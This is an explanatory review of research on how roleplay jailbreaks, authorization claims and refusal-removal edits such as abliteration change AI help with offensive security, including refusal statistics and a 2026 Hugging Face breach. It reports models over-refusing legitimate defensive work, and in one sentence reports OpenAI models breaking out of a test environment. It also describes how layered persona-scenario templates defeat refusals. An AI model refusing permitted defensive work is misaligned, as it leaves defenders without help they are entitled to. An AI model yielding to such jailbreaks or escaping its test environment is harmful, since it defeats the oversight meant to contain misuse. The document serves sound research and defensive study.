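# How roleplay prompts and removed safety training change AI help with offensive security

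## What is being compared, and how is willingness told apart from ability?

Offensive security is the work of finding weaknesses in computer systems and exploiting them. Criminals do much the same things without permission, but much of the work is legal and paid. In a penetration test, a company hires a team to attack its own network and report how it got in. Vulnerability researchers look for flaws in software so that the vendor can fix them, and they often have to write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) to show that the flaw matters. Students and professionals practise on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, contained exercises in which they break into a deliberately weak program and retrieve a hidden string.

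Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do a good part of this work. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) lists the skills involved: discovering vulnerabilities, exploiting them, moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network, and chaining tools into a longer attack. It calls a model cyber-capable if it can do such tasks as an agent, working over many steps with tools such as a command line. The definition more or less has to leave out intent, because hired testers and thieves both use every skill on the list.

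The wording of a request doesn't separate defenders from attackers either. For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 prompts from a college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. A defender who asks how a piece of malware keeps its foothold on a machine uses the same words as someone who wants to build malware. The difference is whether they have permission, which depends on contracts and ownership and can't be established from the text of a prompt. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI agents cannot reliably verify authorization. A model that refuses all testing of live systems is useless to professionals, but if it accepts any user's claim to be authorized, criminals can get its help by lying.

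### Refusal, and two ways past it

Models learn to refuse requests through training. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples or ratings. In one common method, people rank alternative answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they ranked higher. In other methods, a second AI ranks the answers, or the model trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. When the preferred answer to a harmful request is a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse similar requests. This part of the process, called safety fine-tuning, need not erase what the model has learned about the subject.

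The baseline for comparison is the safety-tuned model as its developer released it, given an ordinary prompt. A user who gets a refusal can change the prompt or the model.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. It may use roleplay, giving the model or the user a part that makes the request seem acceptable, or it may claim that the work is authorized, which may well be true. The prompt doesn't change the model itself, so the next user with an ordinary prompt gets the same refusals as before.

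Changing the model means altering its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, or interfering with its internal activity while it runs. One method is to fine-tune the model further on examples of compliance. Another, called abliteration, is to find the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and remove it. Both methods produce an unrestricted model, which largely stops refusing, whatever the prompt. Developers sometimes make such versions for testing and call them helpful-only models. Outsiders usually need an open-weight model, one whose weights are public.

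David and Gervais (2026) argue in *Ablating Safety* that prompting a model to comply and editing it to comply should be treated separately, because the two may expose different capabilities and fail in different ways. They therefore test the edited models and, as a separate condition, a prompt that states the work is authorized.

### Willing, able, or neither

A model can fail a hacking test because it declined the task or because it tried and got it wrong. If the test records only whether each task was solved, the two look identical.

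*Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) separated willingness from ability by asking models to rewrite 70 samples of safe Python code so that each contained SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database through an input field. The purpose was to make training data for tools that detect such flaws. The models were three sizes of one open-weight family, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The largest refused every prompt in all three runs, which hid its ability to do the task. After abliteration, an edit that removes refusals, it produced the flaw in 88% of cases on one set of samples and 97% on the other. The smallest had rarely refused even before the edit, and afterwards it succeeded in only 25% and 48% of cases, no better than before, because it mostly lacked the ability.

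"Willingness" here means whether the output is an attempt at the task, which can be observed. The term implies nothing about what a model wants.

Scoring is harder when a model refuses some tasks and attempts others. As an invented example, suppose a baseline model and its unrestricted version each receive the same 100 tasks.

| Invented example | Baseline | Unrestricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks refused | 60 | 0 |
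| Tasks attempted | 40 | 100 |
| Tasks solved | 20 | 25 |
| Success per task | 20% | 25% |
| Success per attempt | 50% | 25% |

Removing refusals raised success per task by five points and halved success per attempt. A headline could report either figure and be accurate.

The table can't show whether the edit damaged the model, because two different outcomes would give the same totals. Perhaps the 40 tasks that the baseline attempted were the easy ones, and the unrestricted version solved the same 20 of them plus 5 of the 60 harder ones. Then the edit did no damage, and most of the new attempts were at tasks the model couldn't do. Or perhaps the unrestricted version solved only 10 of the original 40 and 15 of the other 60. Then the edit did harm the model, and the successes on newly attempted tasks hid the harm. Telling these cases apart requires a record of which tasks each version solved,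 so Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, give both versions identical tasks and count those that only one of them solved.

Success per attempt doesn't have to fall after abliteration. In the experiment by Carleo and colleagues, the mid-sized model refused 73% of the prompts built on longer web applications. It produced the flaw in only 22% of all prompts, mostly because of these refusals, but succeeded in about 81% of the prompts it attempted. After abliteration, it attempted every prompt and succeeded in 90%. The 81% is based on just 16 attempts, so the rise to 90% means little, but there is no sign of a collapse.

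### Five measurements

*Ablating Safety* gives a way to measure this distinction. The original model is M, the change made to it is T, and the changed model is T(M). David and Gervais run T(M) on three sets of prompts and compute five averages from the results. The sets are authorized security tasks, harmless general tasks, and harmful requests outside the authorized work.

| Quantity | Averaged over | What it misses on its own |
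|---|---|---|
| Refusal, R(T) | Authorized security prompts | Whether the answers that replace the refusals are any good |
| Attempt, A(T) | Authorized security prompts | An attempt can be wrong, useless or incoherent |
| Task score, S(T) | Authorized security prompts | A low score may mean refusal or inability |
| General score, G(T) | Harmless general prompts | Security skill can change while general skill stays put |
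| Unsafe compliance, H(T) | Harmful requests outside the authorized work | A low figure may come from a model too damaged to answer |

The last row measures spillover. A security firm might want a model that stops refusing penetration tests, but presumably not one that also starts helping with everything else it used to refuse.

S averages over every security prompt, including the refused ones, so it measures success per task. Dividing it by A gives roughly the success per attempt, which in the invented example is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50 for the baseline and 0.25/1.00 = 0.25 for the unrestricted version. Under the scheme, if refusal falls and the task score stays the same, the results support only the claim that refusal fell. If the general score falls too, the edit may have damaged competence as well as refusal, and if H rises, the edit has increased the potential for misuse. As a control, the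 researchers make a comparable edit in a random direction. If this has the same effect as the targeted edit, the experiment has not shown that the targeted direction is specific to refusal.

The scheme is better than its first implementation. Only 10 of the test suite's 60 prompts cover spillover, so a single answer moves a model's H by ten percentage points. The security tasks are defensive (repairing code, analysing patches, sorting vulnerability reports), so they only mildly test what a model could do in an attack. The design also calls for a check on whether the model substantively tries, but the scoring rules count any non-empty answer that isn't a refusal as an attempt, so in practice A adds little to R.

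Other researchers multiply measures of willingness and ability to get a single score. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measure how often a model complies with openly dangerous questions and how accurately it answers harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects. They call the product the model's effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the difference in this product between the released model and the same model without its safeguards. In round numbers, a model with 80% accuracy that complies 5% of the time scores 0.04. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 95% and leaves accuracy unchanged, it scores 0.76, a gap of 0.72. Jones and colleagues similarly calculate a "utility" score for security agents as proficiency times the share of tasks not refused.

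This is convenient, and it avoids publishing a test with correct answers to dangerous questions. But the product is accurate only if skill measured on one set of tasks carries over to another. In the invented example, the baseline solves half of what it attempts, so by the same logic a version that attempts everything should solve 50 tasks, yet it solves only 25. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their figure may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless stand-ins.

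### Scoring the answers

All of these quantities depend on a person or program classifying each answer. Researchers automate this because they have thousands of answers to sort.

The easiest way to detect refusals is to search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". This works fairly well on general prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of responses, compared with 96.3% for a classifier trained to detect refusals, and that the human readers disagreed about answers that partly complied. Phrase matching did worse on security prompts. When Campbell and colleagues had three people label 200 responses, their phrase list flagged 50% as refusals, while the people counted 35%. The list included warnings such as "potentially harmful", which can also appear in a complete answer.

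Phrase matching can also make the opposite error and count a response as compliant when it isn't, which is more worrying for a comparison of this kind. The matcher in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of steering models through their internal activity, missed soft refusals, which decline without a stock phrase. At the strongest settings, steering damaged the model's output so badly that it repeated itself. The matcher found no refusal phrases in this output and scored it as non-refusal, and its agreement with an independent judge dropped to 50%.

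A second method is to have another language model judge the answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reasons to doubt these judges, even though their ability to follow meaning should help them do better. The study gathered 6,642 human labels for answers that models gave under several kinds of jailbreak, on a five-step scale from explicit refusal to full compliance. Automated judges did on average only slightly better than chance against these labels, and many attacks looked more successful than they were. Some attacks generate thousands of answers and keep the one the judge scores highest, which selects for the judge's mistakes. However, people labelled only answers that an earlier automated judge had marked as harmful, so the sample mostly lacks flat refusals, which are easy to judge. Judges would do better on an ordinary mix of answers. Still, the choice of judge can greatly affect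 the results. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, two judging models differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave for the same models.

Even a judge that made no errors on that five-step scale would measure willingness rather than ability, because the people who labelled the answers scored intent to comply. They counted malicious code as harmful even if it would never run.

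It's better to measure ability by running what the model produces. In CyberGym, a benchmark built from real software flaws, the model has to produce an input that triggers a given flaw. The attempt passes if the input crashes the vulnerable version of the program and leaves the repaired version running normally. It is hard to pass with an answer that only sounds convincing, so a pass is good evidence of skill. A failure is much less informative. The model may have refused, run out of time or lost its connection, and Zabihi and Pelaseyed point out that neither a missing file nor an early stop shows a refusal. The test itself can also be at fault, and they dropped one vulnerability from every model's results because its test environment didn't work properly.

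Tool formats cause similar trouble. An agent has to issue commands in a prescribed form, and a model that gets the form wrong fails before its security skill is tested. In pilot runs for *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026), David and Gervais found that repeated file listings and malformed tool calls dominated the official models' failures. They changed the controlling software to repair some of these errors but kept the same success criteria. Other cases are less clear. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes models that outlined the steps of a CTF challenge instead of carrying them out, and suggests that safety fine-tuning may be the reason. An executable check scores both such an outline and a failed exploit as zero.

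One remedy is to rerun refusals and leave them out of the ability score, as *PentestEval* (2025), a penetration-testing benchmark, does. It recorded only 6 refusals in 648 runs that called for exploit code, so the rule had little effect there, but it would have a large effect for a model that refuses 60 tasks in 100.

Automated checks that look for features of a right answer are a middle option between reading an answer and running it, and they deserve less trust than they tend to get. Carleo and colleagues ran three code scanners over 630 outputs from their edited models. At least one scanner reported the flaw in 473, but all three agreed on only 71 of those, so two of the researchers read every flagged output. *Ablating Safety* scores most of its tasks by whether the answer mentions a set of required concepts. An answer can mention them and still propose a repair that doesn't work, but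 David and Gervais added executable tests for only four repair tasks.

### Why an "uncensored" copy is an imperfect comparison

Even if the scoring works, the comparison assumes that the two models differ only in refusal, which is often doubtful. Many of the unrestricted models that researchers test come from third parties, who alter an open-weight model and publish it under a label such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". The label is the publisher's description and, as Zabihi and Pelaseyed stress, isn't evidence that the removal of refusal was the only change.

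In their agent study, David and Gervais call these derivatives "not perfect counterfactuals" and list what else may have changed. Editing the weights may disturb unrelated skills. The publisher may have fine-tuned the model on new material, which can teach it new things as well as make it refuse less. Many copies are quantized, or compressed by storing each weight less precisely, which can change how they perform. The chat template, a small file that arranges the conversation and any tool results into the form the model expects, may also differ. Zabihi and Pelaseyed found that one edited model came with an older template than the official release. Both templates formatted sample conversations identically, but the researchers could not reconstruct the exact inputs of the real runs.

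The usual multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to a model's general ability. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models to remove their safeguards, and multiple-choice accuracy held up. But on harmless trivia questions that required a written answer, the same models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals.

Researchers can guard against some of this. Carleo and colleagues made their own edited models and accepted one only if it refused at most 5% of harmful test prompts, predicted harmless text about as well as the original, and still wrote sensible Python. David and Gervais tested every pair of models on ordinary programming tasks as well as security ones. If the unrestricted version also does better at ordinary programming, as it did in two of their four pairs, security refusals alone can't explain its advantage in security.

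Two results can differ for reasons other than the models. Zabihi and Pelaseyed compared their own runs of one model family with runs by outside providers on the same 120 CyberGym tasks. The abliterated version solved more tasks than the official one in their runs, but fewer in the providers' runs. The serving set-up, the agent software and the grading all differed, and nobody could confirm that the providers had used the same edited model.

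## How much security work do safety-tuned models refuse?

Bypassing refusals only matters for requests that a model would otherwise refuse. Published refusal rates for security work range from zero to 100%, sometimes for the same model, and depend heavily on what researchers ask for and how they ask.

### Requests typed by defenders

Safety-tuned models refused 291 of 2,390 requests (12.2%) in the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, and every refusal blocked legitimate work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. All three date from 2024, so these rates don't reliably indicate how often current models refuse.

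The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (tightening a machine's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis. Campbell and colleagues think that models refuse most where defenders have to talk about attacks. That fits malware analysis, but it doesn't explain why hardening had the highest refusal rate, since it is one of the most defensive kinds of security work. The categories are also rough, because a script put each prompt in the first category whose keywords it matched.

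The researchers also listed eleven words that attackers tend to use, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained one of these words and 11.2% of the prompts that didn't, a ratio of 2.72. Combined with the overall refusal rate, these figures imply that about 120 prompts contained a listed word and that the comparison group was the other 2,270 or so. These are not matched pairs, so the figures don't support the paper's description of the two groups as semantically equivalent. A prompt containing "exploit" may well have asked for something more sensitive.

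By the same arithmetic, only about 37 of the 291 refusals were for prompts with a listed word, so something else must have triggered the other 250 or so. To find out what, Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. A classifier given only whether a prompt contained a listed word or a claim of authorization scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given each prompt's embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, scored 0.827. The models seem to have learned to refuse prompts that are close in meaning to harmful requests, which can easily include a defender's question about malware. When students said their work was authorized, that didn't reliably prevent refusals, and if anything it was associated with more of them.

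Campbell and colleagues call their refusal rates upper bounds because their phrase list over-counted refusals. It isn't clear that this holds for the full set of responses. The list flagged half of the responses in the sample that people checked but only 12.2% of all responses, so the sample can't have been representative, and its error rate doesn't directly apply to the full set.

### Technical tasks in a test environment

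Models rarely refuse requests in several benchmarks built from technical tasks. *PentestEval* splits an attack on a website into stages and tests nine models on each stage, using 12 deliberately vulnerable sites. The models refused 4 of 324 requests to write an exploit and 2 of 324 requests to repair one that had failed, which is 0.93% of these requests combined. They refused no requests in the earlier stages, where they looked for weaknesses and decided which to attack first.

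Both studies included GPT-4o. It refused about a tenth of the students' defensive requests, but only 1 of the 72 PentestEval requests to write or repair a working exploit. If refusal tracked how dangerous the output was, GPT-4o should have refused the exploit requests more often than the defensive ones.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports no lasting refusals in 400 penetration-testing runs by four models, although the controlling software answered early objections by restating once that the work was authorized. In the experiment by Carleo and colleagues, one of these models, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, had refused every request to plant a flaw in safe code. An earlier draft of the 400-run study gave Claude a refusal rate of 42%, but the researchers withdrew that figure after realizing they had counted capacity failures at Anthropic's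 service as refusals.

None of these studies gave the same model the same task both as a chat request and as a technical task, so the explanation for the gap is partly guesswork. Models may refuse text that resembles the harmful requests they saw in training. A blunt chat request, which only names what the user wants in a sentence or two, resembles those most closely. A benchmark request usually also includes a description of the weakness, the target's address, documentation for the tools and a required output format, so it reads like an ordinary programming job. Benchmarks often add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the request, which may describe the work as security testing.

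The system prompt alone may greatly affect how often a model refuses. *BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark built on software with real bug bounties, reports that OpenAI's o3 refused 14.1% of the time in one agent program and 0.37% in another. It attributes the difference to the programs' instructions.

However, a test environment doesn't guarantee compliance. Jones and colleagues gave eight models 20 web-hacking challenges, five times each, in several set-ups. In one, the models faced bare practice pages that appeared under the web address of a real organisation in government, healthcare, power or transport. In another, both the address and the surrounding website were real, and the researchers had inserted pages with flaws into the site. The wording of the requests also differed.

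| Model | Refused: practice pages at a real address | Refused: real website with inserted flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less |

Most of the models refused to attack a dummy and agreed to attack something that looked like a working hospital or government site, which is close to the reverse of what one would want. Jones and colleagues conclude that refusal depends almost entirely on the request, including the address in it, rather than on what the model finds when it looks at the target. They stopped Claude Opus 4.5 after it had loaded its first page from the more realistic sites and asked what it was looking at. It recognised a live site 85% of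 the time, but it had refused none of those tasks. Across all eight models, only 18 of 800 runs in that set-up ended with the model inspecting the site first and then refusing, as the researchers had hoped.

Benchmarks also report different refusal rates because they define refusal differently. Campbell and colleagues counted flat refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and answers too generic to act on. PentestEval counted a response as a refusal only if the model clearly hadn't attempted the task. A hedged, half-useful answer therefore counts as a refusal only in Campbell and colleagues' study.

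### Filters outside the model

Some newer systems refuse technical tasks fairly often. In *MobileCybench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents two hours per run to find and exploit vulnerabilities in 13 Android apps. Among the runs that left a transcript, refusals occurred in 25.0% with Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and in 42.4% with the newer Opus 5. Anthropic had verified the account for security work, so ordinary users would presumably see more refusals. The transcripts of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.2 contained no refusals, though the OpenAI account also had special access for security work.

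The Claude refusals were error messages from the provider's service. The error was the last entry in the transcript in 51 of the 66 affected runs. In 11 of the 66, the agent still produced a working exploit, because it had either saved one before the error or continued working afterwards.

OpenAI also has filters of this kind. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI's default filters blocked every exploit attempt that GPT-5.5 made under default prompting. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.4 itself refused to continue 36 times, and the open-weight GLM-5.1 did so 23 times.

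Refusals learned in safety fine-tuning are part of the model's weights, whereas a provider's filter is part of its service and doesn't apply when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computers. A refusal rate for a hosted model now reflects the model, the filter and the account's access level together, so two researchers testing the same model can get different rates if their accounts differ.

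### The refusals at Hugging Face

Such refusals caused trouble during the response to a real break-in. From 9 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's analysts wanted AI models to go through the attack log, which contained more than 17,000 events.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysts first tried leading models through commercial services. They had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The analysts then ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, from leaving the company.

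In its disclosure, Hugging Face credited the detection of the attack to its existing monitoring system, which uses an AI model that it didn't name, and mentioned GLM-5.2 only for the analysis afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported instead that the company had used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, both to detect the attack and to understand its scope. The disclosure didn't name the models that had refused, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that a second account from the company, published on 27 July, identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They had "refused a large part of that work", which suggests that they did some of it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says that the guardrails treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one.

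Hugging Face named the published release of GLM-5.2, not an unrestricted copy, so switching probably helped the analysts avoid the providers' filters more than any refusals trained into a model.

When Hugging Face wrote its first account of the attack, it didn't know what had attacked it. It guessed at a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one, and complained that the attacker was free of the rules that had hindered its own analysts. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, explains that the attack came from OpenAI's models, which broke out of a test environment while the company was testing their hacking skills with guardrails off. The case is therefore good evidence that guardrails can obstruct defenders, but it provides little evidence about which models criminals can get.

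### Who pays for over-refusal?

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals like these give attackers an advantage, because attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse, while a company's security staff will usually rely on safety-tuned ones. Campbell and colleagues expect the problem to grow with autonomous agents, since a person can reword a refused question but an agent may fail without anyone noticing. Willison thinks the Hugging Face episode is the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. SANS, which trains security professionals, concluded from the episode that a tested model can serve as a fallback but an exception process can't. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, concluded that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

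The argument for tolerating some over-refusal is that defenders and attackers use the same words, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers will sometimes stop defenders. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) similarly notes that stronger safety training makes models more robust against harmful requests but can also make them refuse harmless ones that sound risky. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

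Providers can try to make refusals less disruptive for legitimate users. When Fable's filters flag a security request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. More than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such switch, according to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But that figure includes users who never ask about security, so a security team could run into the filters far more often. A fallback also helps only if the second model does the task, and an Opus model was among those that refused at Hugging Face.

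None of this evidence directly measures the benefit of refusing. The 12.2% from the student competition reflects only the harm, and nobody knows how many attackers the same refusals would have stopped. The benefit probably varies with the task. An open-weight model was good enough at reading an attack log, so refusing that work keeps little from attackers. The same model was well behind at finding and exploiting new flaws. When Zhang and colleagues had the agents attack through a malicious app on the victim's phone, without access to the source code, GLM-5.2 succeeded against 15.4% of the apps and GPT-5.6 Sol against 53.8%. Refusing to write exploits can still deny attackers something that open-weight models don't yet provide, so it is much easier to justify than refusing to help analyse an attack that has already happened.

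## How do roleplay and claims of authorization change the answer?

The easiest way to respond to a refusal is to add context and ask again. A fictional role puts the request inside a story or a game, where nobody is supposed to get hurt. A professional role makes the model or the user a penetration tester, an analyst or an intelligence officer, for whom the request is ordinary work. In an authorization claim, the user states that the system's owner has agreed to the test. A professional role doesn't imply this permission, since a tester needs a new agreement for every client.

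Real prompts tend to combine roleplay with claims of authorization. A prompt that tells the model it is a penetration tester usually also says the test is authorized, so nobody can tell which part changed the answer. Research on security requests has mostly studied professional roles, sometimes set in an invented operation, so much less is known about outright fiction.

### Ten questions in 2024

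*AUTOATTACKER* (Xu, Stokes and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test, using a system that automates the part of an attack after the initial break-in. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused plain requests for attack commands, and the system needed a prompt that would work on the first try. After trying several jailbreaks, the researchers chose one that gave the model the role of an attacker, even though this role does not make the request look legitimate.

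They tried the roleplay prompt on ten questions about penetration testing, on topics such as stealing credentials and moving between machines. Without it, GPT-4 answered one question, while GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 answered none. With it, all four models answered all ten.

A change from 1 answer in 40 to 40 in 40 isn't luck, but ten questions are too few to show how reliable the method was. A model that answers only 75% of questions like these has about a one in eighteen chance of answering all ten. The questions also overlap, since four of them are about password hashes, the scrambled form in which computers store passwords. The answers also came back in the system's own command format, which wasn't requested in the plain questions, so the role wasn't the only thing that changed.

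The jailbreak test also counted incorrect answers as successes. All four models scored 100%, although both Llama 2 models gave a command that doesn't exist when asked how to transfer a file. Xu and colleagues then had the models attempt 14 attack tasks in a simulated network. GPT-4 completed each task in at least two of three attempts, GPT-3.5 completed only three of the tasks, and the Llama 2 models completed none.

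### How much of roleplay is the role?

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that examines the parts of a roleplay prompt. The researchers wrote four templates that present a request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a red-team exercise (a simulated attack that tests an organisation's defences) or a historical case study. Each template has a persona, a scenario around the request, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer.

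The study tested every combination of the three parts on 457 harmful requests, using three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections that cover many kinds of harm besides hacking. The table gives averages over the three models, both collections and all four templates. The remaining answers were neither refusals nor harmful help.

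| Parts of the template in the prompt | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The persona alone raised harmful compliance by less than four points, but adding it to a scenario raised it by 31 points. The full template raised harmful compliance by 66 points, compared with the roughly 22 points predicted by adding up the separate effects of its three parts. Most of the 66-point rise also occurred without any persona, so "roleplay" is a slightly misleading name for what these prompts do.

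These figures depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as harmful help. In the full results, which include a fourth model, the judge marked 9,302 of 58,496 labels as uncertain, and most of those labels were "harmful". Chowdhury and colleagues recalculated the effects as if every uncertain label were wrong in the way that would most weaken their findings. In that case, the scenario and closing instructions would still have large effects when combined, but adding a persona to them might have no effect or even a negative one.

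The results for harmless requests raise further doubts about the labels. The researchers wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful request. When Llama-3.1-8B received these with the scenario and closing instructions of the red-team template, a judge labelled 31.4% of its answers harmful. The researchers couldn't tell whether the template led the model to produce harmful content or the judge mistook the style of an attack report for the substance. If the judge was misled by style, the compliance rates for harmful requests are probably somewhat too high as well.

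The researchers also tried the red-team template, which is written in ordinary English, on a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, with all 520 AdvBench requests. The template raised harmful compliance from 2.5% to 34.2% and lowered refusals from 95.0% to 64.8%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B refused only 8.5% under the same template, though that figure comes from a cruder count based on phrases. The 34.2% covers every kind of harm in AdvBench, so it isn't a rate for offensive security specifically.

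Reasoning before answering didn't reduce harmful help much. Qwen3-14B gave harmful help in 97.4% of its answers to AdvBench requests under the templates, and in 91.1% with its reasoning mode on.

### What changes inside the model

One explanation for these results is that roleplay disguises a harmful request so well that the model no longer detects the harm. Chowdhury and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the models' internal states, the long lists of numbers a model uses to represent each piece of text it processes.

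They averaged the internal states for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for the harmless counterparts. The result is a vector, here called a contrast, which captures how the model's processing differs when a request is harmful. Call it *r* for plain requests and *d* for the same requests inside a roleplay template. The score that compares them is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

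score = (*d* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

A score of 1 means that the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and a score of 0 means that none of it remains along that direction. The researchers call the score harmfulness retention when they compute it over the text of the request, and refusal transfer when they compute it at the markers just before the model's reply.

When roleplay turned Llama-3.1-70B's refusal into harmful help, transfer was 0.067, compared with 0.174 when the model kept refusing. Retention was about the same in both cases, at 0.741 and 0.784 respectively. Three smaller models showed the same pattern on AdvBench, with transfer scores of 0.09 to 0.14 when roleplay reversed a refusal and 0.26 to 0.30 when it didn't. Their retention stayed at 0.75 to 0.80 for the reversed refusals.

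The models' internal states still differed between harmful and harmless requests while the models were reading them, but much less of that difference remained by the start of the answer. The researchers describe this as a weakened relay from recognising harm to refusing. "Recognising" here means only that the internal states differ.

Part of this pattern was inevitable because these models process text from left to right. Instructions that come after the request can affect the states at the start of the reply, but not the states recorded over the request. The scores alone therefore don't prove that something failed to pass from one place to the other.

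Editing the internal states gives better evidence. When the researchers added the missing contrast back at the start of the reply, without changing the prompt, refusals returned, in some settings for every request. When they removed the contrast from plain requests, up to 96.8% of the original refusals disappeared, which is close to the permanent effect of abliteration. These top figures are biased upward because the researchers chose the best settings on the same requests they used to measure the effect. But the edits still show that the states at the start of the reply can control whether the model refuses.

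This is not yet a fix, because a related edit meant to undo the scenario's effect also made models refuse harmless requests more often, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 87.4 in Gemma-2-9B. Still, if harm remains detectable in the model's internal state during roleplay, a safeguard could use that signal.

### Rewording refused malware requests

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) tested actual security requests and found much smaller effects. Heverin took about 65 requests for malicious material that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had refused, reworded each one 25 times, and coded the 3,274 answers by hand. Role framing was one of five kinds of rewording. The others changed the amount of detail requested, added limits, made the request hypothetical, or made it more abstract.

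GPT-4o still refused 95.6% of the reworded requests and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. The kind of rewording made little difference. Its association with refusal, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.079 for GPT-4o and 0.088 for GPT-4.1. There is no separate rate for role framing, but it can't have been dramatically more effective than the other kinds of rewording when the association is this weak.

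The type of material requested mattered more. GPT-4.1 gave at least partial help with ransomware text, such as a ransom note, in 24.0% of attempts, and GPT-4o did so in 16.0%. For keylogger code, which secretly records what someone types, the rates were 9.3% and 6.7%. Neither model produced any malware code. The models were therefore most likely to help with the material that takes the least technical skill, which someone could write without a model.

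Even when the average success rate is low, a persistent user may get past a refusal by rewording the request. At least one of the 25 rewordings worked for 27.7% of the original requests to GPT-4o and 31.8% of those to GPT-4.1. If rewording had been equally likely to work on every request, the average rates would imply about 67% and 74%. The successes were thus concentrated in a minority of requests.

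Some of these successes are also less serious than they sound. Two of the five kinds of rewording could make the request milder, for example by changing it to a request for a high-level description, and a model's safeguards haven't necessarily failed if it describes ransomware in general terms. On the other hand, Heverin generated the rewordings without looking at the model's answers, whereas a real attacker would adapt to them.

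The results roughly agree with those of Chowdhury and colleagues, even though the headline figures look different. A persona alone had little effect in both studies, and the high rates that Chowdhury and colleagues found came from complete templates. The two studies used different models and requests, so their results can't be compared exactly.

### When users say they have permission

Studies disagree on whether claims of authorization make models more or less likely to refuse. In the student competition studied by Campbell and colleagues, models refused 21.8% of the prompts that contained a sign of authorization and 11.6% of those that didn't. The researchers suggest that a justification may signal that a request is sensitive, or that models may have learned to associate claims of authorization with jailbreak attempts.

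Prompts that claimed authorization may have been refused more often because they asked for more sensitive things, since people are more likely to justify a request that looks bad. To check this, the researchers had a language model remove the signs of authorization and keep the technical request. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed the same.

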